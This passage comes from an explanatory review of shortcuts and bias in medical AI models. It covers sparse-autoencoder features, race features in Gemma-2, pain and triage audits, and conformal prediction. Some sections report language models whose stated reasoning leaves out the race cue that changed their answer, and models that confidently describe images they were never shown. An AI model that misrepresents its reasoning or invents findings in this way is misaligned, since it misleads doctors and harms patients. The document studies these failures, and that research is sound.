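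Sainsbury and colleagues then predicted death from the average activation of each feature over a patient's record. They compared these predictions with ones made from the ordinary representation and from a count of each kind of event. The table gives the AUROC for two intensive care datasets, eICU-CRD and MIMIC-IV, and one outpatient dataset, INSPECT.

| Dataset | Part of the record used | Sparse features | Ordinary representation | Event counts |
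|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU-CRD | All | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU-CRD | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV | All | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT | All | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT | First year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The near-perfect scores come from leakage, because a complete intensive care record includes end-of-stay entries such as orders for comfort care. Sainsbury and colleagues report the full-record scores only for transparency and treat the 48-hour scores as the real test. They mention removing the entry for the death itself from the event counts but not from the inputs to the other two methods, which may therefore have included it.

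The sparse features did better than the ordinary representation on all three datasets when the records were complete, and worse on all three when the records were cut off early. The researchers suggest that sparse features suit discrete events such as death, while the ordinary representation keeps more information about quantities such as length of stay. Leakage is a simpler explanation for at least part of the advantage. An order for comfort care is a discrete event, so a sparse autoencoder can give it its own feature, which a simple classifier can then use with a single large weight.

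Readable features can therefore encode leakage as easily as signs of disease, and in this study they may have encoded leakage better. They also lost information useful for prediction. On MIMIC-IV, after 48 hours, simple event counts predicted death better than the sparse features did.

Sainsbury and colleagues also tested whether FlatASCEND uses particular features. Warfarin slows blood clotting and raises a blood measurement called the INR, and the futures that the model generates show this rise. The researchers switched off features associated with a high INR and measured how much the rise shrank. Replacing the representation with its rebuilt version would have added about 10% noise, enough to hide the effect of a few features, so they added only the difference that the switch made:

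edited h = h + (rebuilt with the features off − rebuilt with the features on)

This cut the noise about 86-fold. The largest drop in the warfarin effect, 0.140, came from an experiment that weakened the chosen features instead of switching them off. Random sets of the same size lowered it by 0.055 on average, but their results varied so much that none of the four experiments gave a significant result. The model encodes a high INR, but these experiments do not show that it uses these features to link warfarin with INR.

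### Features with a time window

Cutting records off at 48 hours removes most end-of-stay events, but it can still be hard to see when in those 48 hours a feature matters. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, built timing into the dictionary. Each feature has a short list of clinical variables and up to four time windows, each with the shape of a bell curve:

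window(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the hour at the centre of the window and σ sets its width. A feature might combine blood pressure and lactate around hour 10. A second network then learns to select the features behind each prediction, choosing a set that reproduces the original model's score without the others.

The researchers tested the method on five kinds of model, using records from the first 48 hours of intensive care. For four of the five, removing the data that the method marked as important changed the prediction more than removing the data that competing methods marked. Four clinicians judged the features plausible, with mean ratings of 4.07 to 4.40 on a Likert scale.

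Plausibility is a weak test for shortcuts, because a sedation pattern makes clinical sense but still reflects a treatment decision. The method also favours plausible features, because a training penalty encourages each feature to stay within one organ system. A recording habit that affects many systems, such as ordering a full set of blood tests at night, could therefore be split across several features and be harder to notice.

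### Training the dictionary again

Each of these names describes a feature from one particular training run. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained the layer-6 dictionary on the outpatient data three times, changing only the random seed, 21% of the features had a close match in every run. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. At the input, where features mostly correspond to single events, 42% matched. The researchers therefore advise treating individual features as illustrations. The troponin feature comes from a different dataset, but it might not reappear in another run either.

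Heart tracings show a similar problem on a larger scale. Duan and Qiu (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, trained 450 sparse autoencoders on six foundation models for electrocardiograms (ECGs), using five layers, five dictionary sizes and three random seeds for each model. In a repeat with 100,000 ECGs from 48,491 patients, the average similarity between matched features was only 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the model. The spaces that the features jointly spanned overlapped more, with values of 0.70 to 0.78.

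The two results are compatible because different sets of directions can cover the same space. For example, one person can describe places on a map by how far north and east they are, and another by how far northeast and northwest. Both can locate every place, even though none of their directions match. Some of the overlap is expected by chance, because each comparison involved up to 256 directions in a space of 768 dimensions.

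A dictionary without a scanner feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the scanner as a shortcut. Another run might produce such a feature, or the information might be spread over several features. Duan and Qiu suggest comparing the spaces that groups of features span, which are more stable than single features. That would make the results more reproducible but harder to interpret, since the method's appeal is that a person can name features one at a time.

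The benchmark also confirms that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee readable features. Of the six models, HuBERT-ECG had the most accurately reconstructed representations but ranked second to last in how closely single features tracked clinical measurements such as heart rate. ECG-JEPA's features tracked them most closely.

### Pacing spikes in a heart model

*CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined one of those six ECG models, CSFM, in more detail, using a dictionary of 8,192 features. Across 16 diagnoses, the best single feature averaged an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best single number in CSFM's ordinary representation. A weighted sum of all the features did slightly better than one based on the ordinary representation (0.95 against 0.93).

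The benchmark gave the opposite result for single features. In all six models, the best ordinary number tracked the clinical measurements more closely than the best sparse feature did, with average correlations of 0.30–0.42 against 0.27–0.34. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. In CADENCE, there were more than ten times as many sparse features as ordinary numbers to choose from, and the researchers picked the best one using the test data, while the benchmark used training data. CADENCE also used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the tracing, which suits brief events such as an extra heartbeat. Whether sparse features are easier to read than ordinary numbers seems to depend on choices like these.

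One CADENCE feature was active on the sharp spike that a pacemaker produces before each heartbeat. Like a chest drain, the spike is a sign of treatment. It is the right cue for recognising a paced rhythm, but a model that used it to detect the underlying heart disease would do worse in patients who do not yet have a pacemaker.

To test whether features affect predictions, Duan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the ordinary representation, found the feature that contributed most to each classifier's score, and gradually removed it from 80 ECGs. The scores fell for two heart conditions, for age and for death within a year. Removing a random feature, or a feature for an unrelated condition, had no effect. This shows that one feature can matter to a prediction, although a fall was to be expected because the researchers had chosen each feature for its contribution to the score. The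 test does not show that the features were named correctly.

They say that their method makes confounded and shortcut features visible, but they do not demonstrate a shortcut. Their automatic naming could also miss shortcut features, because it left out features that were active in more than 90% of ECGs, in fewer than 20 ECGs, or across many leads (the separate views of the heart that an ECG records). This left 2,991 of the 8,192 features. Noise from a recording device would probably appear in every lead, so the filter could remove a feature that an auditor needs to see.

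### A feature for 1 July

The clearest example of a recording artefact comes from UK Biobank, which also supplied the training data for Delphi-2M. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 participants and decomposed its two layers into 7,712 features.

One feature was active almost entirely for self-reported diagnoses, especially those dated 1 July. Hardly any of these illnesses can have begun on that day, which suggests that the database fills in 1 July when the exact date is unknown. The feature switched off in every case when the researchers changed the date of such diagnoses to 15 June, and switched on in 90.6% of cases when they changed the date of other diagnoses to 1 July.

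Another feature was active for asthma, with a peak in April and May. When asthma diagnoses that had not activated it were moved into April, it switched on in 80.5% of cases. Both features respond to the calendar, but asthma could actually be worse in spring, while the 1 July pattern comes from how the database stores dates. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart from the activations alone and had to know where the dates came from.

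Antal and colleagues also corrected for a common mistake in naming features. A feature that is active for acid reflux will often appear in patients with gastritis, simply because many people with reflux also have gastritis. They therefore calculated how often gastritis should appear, given the diagnoses for which the feature is active:

expected share = sum over diagnoses of (diagnosis's share of the feature's activation × usual share of its cases with gastritis)

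For one reflux feature, the expected share was 31.2% and the observed share was 99.6%, so the feature represents reflux together with gastritis.

These tests show what activates a feature, which is a question about encoding. To study use, the researchers built a classifier for treatment-resistant depression, which they defined as at least two switches between antidepressants in a patient's prescriptions. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the rebuilt representation, with weights q and a constant c. Because the decoder is also a weighted sum, one can rewrite the score in terms of features without changing it:

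score = q · ĥ + c = q · (W_dec z + b_dec) + c = (W_decᵀ q) · z + constant

Each feature's weight is the product of the classifier's weights and the feature's direction. The table shows six of the ten features the researchers selected for display. The weights are per standard deviation of the feature.

| Suggested meaning | Weight | Training runs with a matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +0.069 | 3 of 3 |
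| Lower respiratory infection | +0.054 | 3 of 3 |
| Diagnoses dated 1997–2005 | +0.050 | 3 of 3 |
| Back pain | +0.037 | 2 of 3 |
| Obesity | +0.030 | 3 of 3 |
| Diagnoses recorded mainly in primary care | −0.057 | 1 of 3 |

Here the recording habits do affect the score, because the weights are part of the classifier. The date of a diagnosis counted for about as much as a history of respiratory infection. A doctor could reasonably ask why a diagnosis made between 1997 and 2005 should make a patient seem more likely to have resistant depression.

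The classifier was weak, with an AUROC of 0.643, and it used each patient's whole history, including diagnoses made after the antidepressant switches. The primary-care feature appeared in only one training run. Of the features that were active at least 100 times, 53% recurred in at least two of three runs and 37% in all three. These figures are not directly comparable with the 21% for FlatASCEND because the two studies matched features differently. In both studies, features for single events or diagnoses recurred most often, while features that depended on context were less stable.

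### Correcting the chest-drain shortcut

Once features have names, developers can try to stop a model from relying on the misleading ones. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, tried this on the chest-drain shortcut (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*). To make the shortcut as strong as possible, the researchers used a training set of 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert, each from a different patient. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither.

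In such data the drain predicts the label perfectly. Rebalancing cannot help, because no X-ray is an exception. The information that a drain is not evidence of a collapsed lung has to come from outside the data, and in this experiment it came from a language model.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the representations of RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. They kept the 120 features that best separated the X-rays with a collapsed lung from the rest. Without seeing any drain labels, Claude Opus 5.5 then described each feature and scored it from 0 to 10. With one version of the prompt, it scored whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. With another, it scored whether the feature marked a spurious cue of any kind.

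With the general prompt, 38 features scored at least 8. They included drains crossing the lung, electrodes on the chest, text printed on the image and the image's black border. Earlier researchers had found several of these cues by inspecting heat maps or sorting X-rays by hand.

The researchers then turned these features into directions in the representation. They ranked 600 other X-rays by how active the spurious features were, separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. Within each group, they paired X-rays from the top 40% with X-rays from the bottom 40% and used the differences within the pairs to find up to eight directions. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis keeps the disease out of the differences, which avoids the problem shown in the earlier two-axis example.

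Finally, they trained a linear classifier on the original 1,152 X-rays with a penalty for relying on those directions. In the simplest version, with one direction v and classifier weights w, training minimises

average loss + λ × (w · v)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-axis example, the hospital direction v is (0, 1), so w · v is the classifier's weight on the hospital axis, and the penalty pushes that weight towards zero. The representation still encodes the cue, but the classifier learns not to use it.

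The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when it was trained on balanced data, with equal numbers of all four combinations of disease and drain. With several directions from the language model's features, the penalised classifiers matched the balanced one, and some exceeded it, though the paper shows their scores only in a chart. Methods that erase the drain direction from the representation also closed most of the gap when the researchers supplied drain labels.

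The test set had only 100 patients, 25 for each combination, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The improvement from 33.3% to 56.0% amounts to about six patients. The higher figure means 14 of 25 were correct, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 35% and 75%. It is also a poor result, since random guessing would get about 50% in every group. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the penalty reduces the damage from the shortcut, but it cannot show that the penalty works better than balanced data.

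The method also needed more knowledge of the shortcut than the language model's scores suggest. The 600 X-rays contained equal numbers of all four combinations, which the researchers could arrange only with drain labels. They chose the settings, including the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on another 100 patients with drain labels. In one prompt in the appendix, they even told the language model that every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain. A developer who didn't know about the drain shortcut would have none of this information.

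## Racial and other associations in language models used for clinical tasks

A large language model such as GPT-4 learns mainly from general text, whereas most of the models described so far learned from images, heart tracings or coded records. It first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web pages, books and articles, which can include medical papers and clinical notes. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions.

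A doctor can give a language model a patient's notes and ask whether the patient is at risk of depression. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and "Yes" is more likely than "No" if its logit is higher. The answer depends on what the training text associated with depression and with the details in the notes, not on training with a depression label. For example, if news reports in that text often link a racial group with crime, that link can affect an answer about a patient.

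Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can write out reasons for its answer. If those reasons reliably included the cues the model used, a doctor could spot a shortcut by reading them.

### Sex and race in invented patients

In 2024, Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write short descriptions of patients with particular diseases, like those used to teach medical students. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that women made up 97% of GPT-4's patients with rheumatoid arthritis, compared with about 66% of real patients with the disease. GPT-4 also exaggerated the links between Black patients and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and between Asian patients and hepatitis B.

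In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) gave five widely used models a similar task. All five departed from the real racial distributions in the United States, though GPT-4.1 did so the least.

Some exaggeration comes from the task itself. If two thirds of patients with a disease are women, a model that always describes the most typical patient will describe a woman every time. A set of such cases would mislead students, but it does not show that the model would miss the disease in a man.

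### Activation patching

Ahsan and colleagues wanted to find where a model represents the sex and race of the patient it is describing. They could not inspect GPT-4's internals, so they used OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model that exaggerates demographic patterns in a similar way. In the multiple sclerosis cases it wrote, 94% of the patients were women, compared with about 76% of real patients.

Their method, activation patching, copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another:

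1. Give the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and store its activations for the word "Male" at one layer.
2. Ask the model for a case of multiple sclerosis, and overwrite its activations for one token at the same layer with the stored ones.
3. Compare the probability that the model gives the patient's gender as male before the change (p) and after it (p*).
4. Repeat this for every token and layer.

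The result for each position is a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

The score is 0 if the patch leaves the probability of a male patient unchanged and 1 if it raises that probability to 1. If the probability rises from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.5.

Across six diseases, patching had the strongest effect at layer 18, in the middle of the network, on the last token of the disease's name. Patching at the original strength did not reliably change the patient's gender in the finished cases, but doubling the activations made every patient male and hardly affected the quality of the text. Activations for "prostate", taken from a request for a prostate cancer case, also worked, and they switched the gender in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers.

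A doubled activation may be stronger than anything the model would produce by itself, so these experiments show where in the network one can control gender, but not how much that part normally matters. Even without doubling, however, activations for "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96%.

Race was more spread out across the layers than gender. Patches had an effect at layer 4 and again at layers 18 to 20, but patching a single layer altered race less reliably than gender. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better.

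In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found a similar spread in three other open models. They identified individual neurons associated with racial groups. Reversing the neurons' effect changed some biased predictions, but much of the bias remained. Some associations were indirect. In clinical notes that implied race only through language or country, the neurons associated with White patients corresponded to words such as "Russian" and "Moscow", probably because notes tend to mention a patient's language when the patient needs an interpreter.

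Ahsan and colleagues then took hospital summaries of 1,000 women with anxiety, patched in a sex or a race, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. For the comparison by sex, they first replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient".

The share of "yes" answers was 3.5 percentage points higher for female than for male patients, and 8.25 points higher for Black than for White patients. These gaps are averages over four wordings of the question, and they varied between wordings by 2.2 and 5.8 points, respectively. When the prompt explicitly stated the patient's race, the racial gap was 4.3 points.

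Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so a higher estimate for a woman may be justified. But a doctor who asks what a patient's own history shows may not want an answer that also reflects how often other women receive the diagnosis.

### A feature for Black identity

Activation patching requires researchers to choose the attribute in advance. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders to see what else a model associates with race. They studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2, using existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features each.

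The published names of these features were based on general text, and several were misleading for medicine. One feature, labelled as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs, was active for heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model rename the features using clinical notes.

Features related to race were found by training a probe to predict from a hospital discharge note whether the patient was Black or White. In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African-American identity. That feature alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race.

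That low percentage does not rule out explicit mentions of race as the explanation. If one patient in ten were Black and every mention referred to a Black patient, mentions alone would give an AUROC of about 0.7. The passages that activated the feature most strongly are better evidence that it encodes more than the patient's stated race. Some contained "Black" or "African-American", and others described conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But the feature was also active on passages about cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and an altercation with the police.

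Ahsan and Wallace then tested whether the feature affects answers by steering, which means changing a feature's activation while the model is running:

new activation = old activation + α × largest activation of any feature

Researchers gave the models 500 hospital summaries and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Raising the feature for Black identity increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature for White identity lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

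These figures show a strong association inside the models, but they do not measure how much a patient's race normally changes the answer. The feature is also active for gunshot wounds and incarceration, so raising it may suggest violence as well as race. The researchers chose α partly by how many "yes" answers it produced on a separate set of summaries, which favours large effects. The White features were an imperfect comparison because they were also active for phrases such as "white blood cell" and came from later layers.

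### Removing the feature

If the feature causes biased answers, switching it off should reduce the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tested this on invented cases for three conditions. For comparison, they left the feature on and added an instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics. The table gives the share of cases with a Black patient.

| Condition (model) | No change | Feature removed | Instruction |
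|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 73% | 84% |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. To test more realistic tasks, the researchers then inserted "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical patient notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. They also used Q-Pain, a set of invented cases in which every patient should receive pain medication.

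For each answer, the researchers subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes". The table shows how much higher this difference was for Black patients, and how much it changed when the researchers removed all the features they had linked to race (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one).

| Task | Model | Black minus White | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
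| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

If "Yes" and "No" are otherwise equally likely, a difference of 0.51 raises the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 62%, and a difference of 0.15 raises it to 54%. The smaller model was slightly more likely to offer Black patients pain medication, and the larger one was slightly less likely to.

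Removing the features narrowed the racial gap slightly for fibroids and high blood pressure and made no difference in the other three tasks. Removing race features from five layers at once did not help. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of the five tasks, but in the cocaine task it overcorrected, making "Yes" more likely for White patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that when a model reads a real patient's notes, it represents race more diffusely and mixes it with clinical concepts. The patching results for race make this plausible. In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan said that an active feature could show that "race is being factored in". The removal results do not support using a feature this way, because a race feature can be active in these tasks and have almost no effect on the answer.

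Both Gemma-2 models are small and date from 2024, and the notes came from one Boston hospital. In a newer open model, gpt-oss-20b, the researchers found a similar feature that was active for Black identity, cocaine and incarceration, but they did not report steering it.

### Race and sex in newer models

Researchers who cannot inspect a model's activations can still change the patient's race or sex in the prompt and compare the answers. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, did this in November 2026 with 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They used 50 Q-Pain cases and six new ones. Each patient was a man or a woman from one of four racial groups, and the prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name.

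None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Correcting within each model separately left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients. In earlier research, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated demographic groups differently on Q-Pain.

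A model's answer can also change when the prompt stays the same, because the model generates text partly at random. Young and Matthews therefore measured how often this happened. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer only slightly more often than repeating the same prompt did, by a median of half a percentage point. Answers differed much more between models, with the White man receiving the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings.

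These results are compatible with the small gaps in Gemma-2, since a shift in logits may not change an answer. If a model's probability of offering medication is 95%, lowering the logit difference by 0.20 reduces it to 94%. Young and Matthews also could not rule out modest differences in opioid decisions, and they mostly tested smaller, cheaper models rather than each company's most capable model.

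Pain treatment may also be a favourable case. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models' recommendations differed by patients' race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity without medical reason. Young and Matthews cite another emergency study in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in patients' priority, while race, language and insurance did not.

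Deleting race from the notes does not reliably prevent bias, because other details can stand in for race. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, cites research in which such details triggered bias even after explicit identifiers were removed. Prompts about equity can also cause errors. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026), a test of 47 models, such prompts led models to attribute to patients demographic characteristics that the question had not mentioned. In a small share of cases, this changed the answer to a wrong one.

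### What the stated reasons leave out

In the belligerence experiment, Ahsan and Wallace also asked the models to explain their answers. They searched the explanations for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none, even though raising the feature had changed many answers. The models did usually name the patient's race on a separate line when the prompt asked for it. In one example, the answer changed from no to yes and the explanation cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication, which would give a doctor no reason to suspect that race had played a part.

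*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' stated reasoning by editing clinical details in exam questions. One edit changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. In 72.9% of cases across 11 open models, the reasoning did not mention the edit and the answer stayed the same.

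That figure overstates the problem. Two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of 197 edited questions, so a model could usually keep its answer, and a good explanation can leave out a detail that doesn't matter. Two other results suggest more strongly that the written reasoning had little influence on these models' answers. Corrupting the reasoning before the model continued from it barely changed accuracy, and asking for reasoning did not improve accuracy in the first place.

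Most of the models were small. Xu and colleagues also tested three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They could not read these models' reasoning, but the models' answers changed in a similar way after edits. The result may not apply to newer models that reason at length before answering.

### Exam questions without the right answer

A model can also answer an exam question correctly by recognising a familiar pairing of symptoms and answer. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should still reject the remaining options, but one that relied on recognising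 the answer would no longer find it.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |

All six models did worse, which suggests that their original scores depended partly on familiar answers. But the altered questions may also be harder for someone who reasons correctly, because rejecting every option takes more certainty than choosing the best one. The study had no human comparison, so it is unclear how much harder they are.

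The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may lose less accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two that generate long reasoning before they answer, lost the least. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 scored about 96% on the unaltered test, so that test now does little to distinguish strong models.

The wording of the options can also reveal the correct answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, found that the correct option in some image-based questions was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When they edited the options to remove this cue, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the edited wrong options more often and the unedited wrong ones less often, which shows that they had been using length or detail as a cue and that the questions had not simply become harder.

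### Image questions without the image

Wang and colleagues also removed the images. Accuracy averaged 63% with the image, question and options, 54% without the image, and 30% with the options alone.

Stronger models can also answer many such questions without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images in six tests from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models, which kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that is chance, since guessing among five options gives 20%. But a small text-only model, trained on chest X-ray questions with the images removed, outscored radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same collection. Like the file-width rule for retinal photographs, this crude method showed that a high score did not require interpreting the images.

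The models rarely pointed out that an image was missing. In a separate test, they confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's invented findings were biased towards serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma, so a failed upload could lead to a false alarm.

Other tests do require the image. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, the accuracy of models including GPT-5 fell close to chance without the images. In *JMed48k* (2026), which uses Japanese licensing exams, commercial models got many questions wrong that they had answered correctly with the images, while specialised medical models seemed to rely more on the text.

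Removing an image shows whether a model can answer without it, but the model may still use the image when it has one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. If the original showed fluid around the lungs and the replacement didn't, a model that read both correctly would change its answer.

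One of the eight open systems tested answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. Four used the image, but they changed only 48–60% of their correct answers when it was replaced with one that called for the opposite answer, and they changed 18–26% when the new image called for the same answer. On a balanced set of 200 X-rays, the systems were right 50–73% of the time, compared with 82% and 86% for two radiologists.

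Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The systems' confidence was no higher for correct answers that depended on this area than for correct answers that did not, so a doctor could not use it to tell the two apart.

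## Whether a single prediction can be shown to be unjustified

An audit describes how a model behaves over many patients, but doctors have to make decisions about individual patients. Researchers have therefore proposed several warning signals that a system could attach to each prediction.

The chest-drain model is a useful test of these signals. It relied only on the drain and gave every patient without one a 17% risk of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), which was the correct rate for such patients at the hospital that supplied its training data. Suppose an emergency department now uses the model for 200 untreated patients, 60 of whom (30%) have a collapsed lung. None has a drain, so the model gives all 200 a 17% risk and doesn't distinguish patients who have a collapsed lung from those who don't. Each image looks ordinary compared with the training images, because more than half of those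 had no drain either.

### Calibrated probabilities

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. At the training hospital, the model's prediction of a 17% risk of a collapsed lung for patients without a drain was perfectly calibrated. The same prediction is too low in the emergency department, but no single patient can show this, because a patient either has a collapsed lung or doesn't, and both are compatible with a risk of 17%.

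A model can also be well calibrated when the cue it relies on is uninformative. If the emergency department adjusted the model to its own patients, everyone would get a risk of 30%. Those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC would still be 0.5. A model trained on a faulty label, such as health spending used as a proxy for illness, can also pass a calibration check.

A model that is well calibrated at one hospital can be poorly calibrated at another. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on data from a hospital in India. On 61 test patients from the same data, all five had an AUROC of 1.00, and after adjustment each model's predicted risks differed from the observed frequencies by an average of at most 0.022. On 97 patients from Boston, the average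 difference was 0.68 to 0.76 and the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.58. This was a deliberately harsh test. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the training data, and the disease was much rarer among the Boston patients (24%, compared with 63% in the Indian data).

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single probability with a set of possible answers. The procedure for a yes-or-no diagnosis is as follows:

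1. Choose a target, such as 90%, and take n patients with known answers whom the model has not trained on.
2. Give each of them a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible answer would have, and keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

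The set then contains the correct answer with at least 90% probability, however bad the model is. This requires only that the new patient and the n earlier ones are exchangeable, which holds if they are all random draws from the same population.

For the drain model, 1,000 new patients from the training hospital would have these scores:

| Patients | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drain, pneumothorax | 400 | 0.06 |
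| No drain, no pneumothorax | 475 | 0.17 |
| No drain, pneumothorax | 100 | 0.83 |
| Drain, no pneumothorax | 25 | 0.94 |

With a target of 90%, the threshold is the 901st score, 0.83, and every patient without a drain gets both answers, "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax". This correctly indicates uncertainty in the emergency department, where the model cannot distinguish patients who are ill from those who are not. But with a target of 85%, the threshold is the 851st score, 0.17, and every patient without a drain gets only "no pneumothorax". At the training hospital, the sets still contain the correct answer for 87.5% of patients, so the guarantee holds. In the emergency department, they contain it for 70% of patients and for none of the 60 who are ill.

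The guarantee is an average over patients, so it can hold while the sets fail for one kind of patient. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of death in intensive care from first-day data, using records from 82 US hospitals. The sets were meant to contain the correct outcome for 90% of patients. In one version, they did so for 89.5% of all patients but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the sets could miss most deaths and still come close to the target. Calibrating separately by outcome and predicted risk raised the figure for those who died to 90.8%, but the sets for 63.7% of patients then included both death and survival.

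In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) report a similar imbalance for seven skin conditions. The share of prediction sets that contained the correct answer was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma. They also point out that with two possible answers, a model can meet a 90% target by giving both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the rest.

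Requiring the same guarantee for each patient does not solve this problem. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), Zhong, Tai and colleagues recount that such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the data, unless the prediction sets are too wide to be useful. A finite set of earlier patients contains too few who closely resemble the new one. Guarantees for chosen groups are possible, but on hospital data from Boston, several methods that improved coverage for sensitive groups also produced much larger sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that the standard guarantee also averages over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can leave the hospital with poor coverage.

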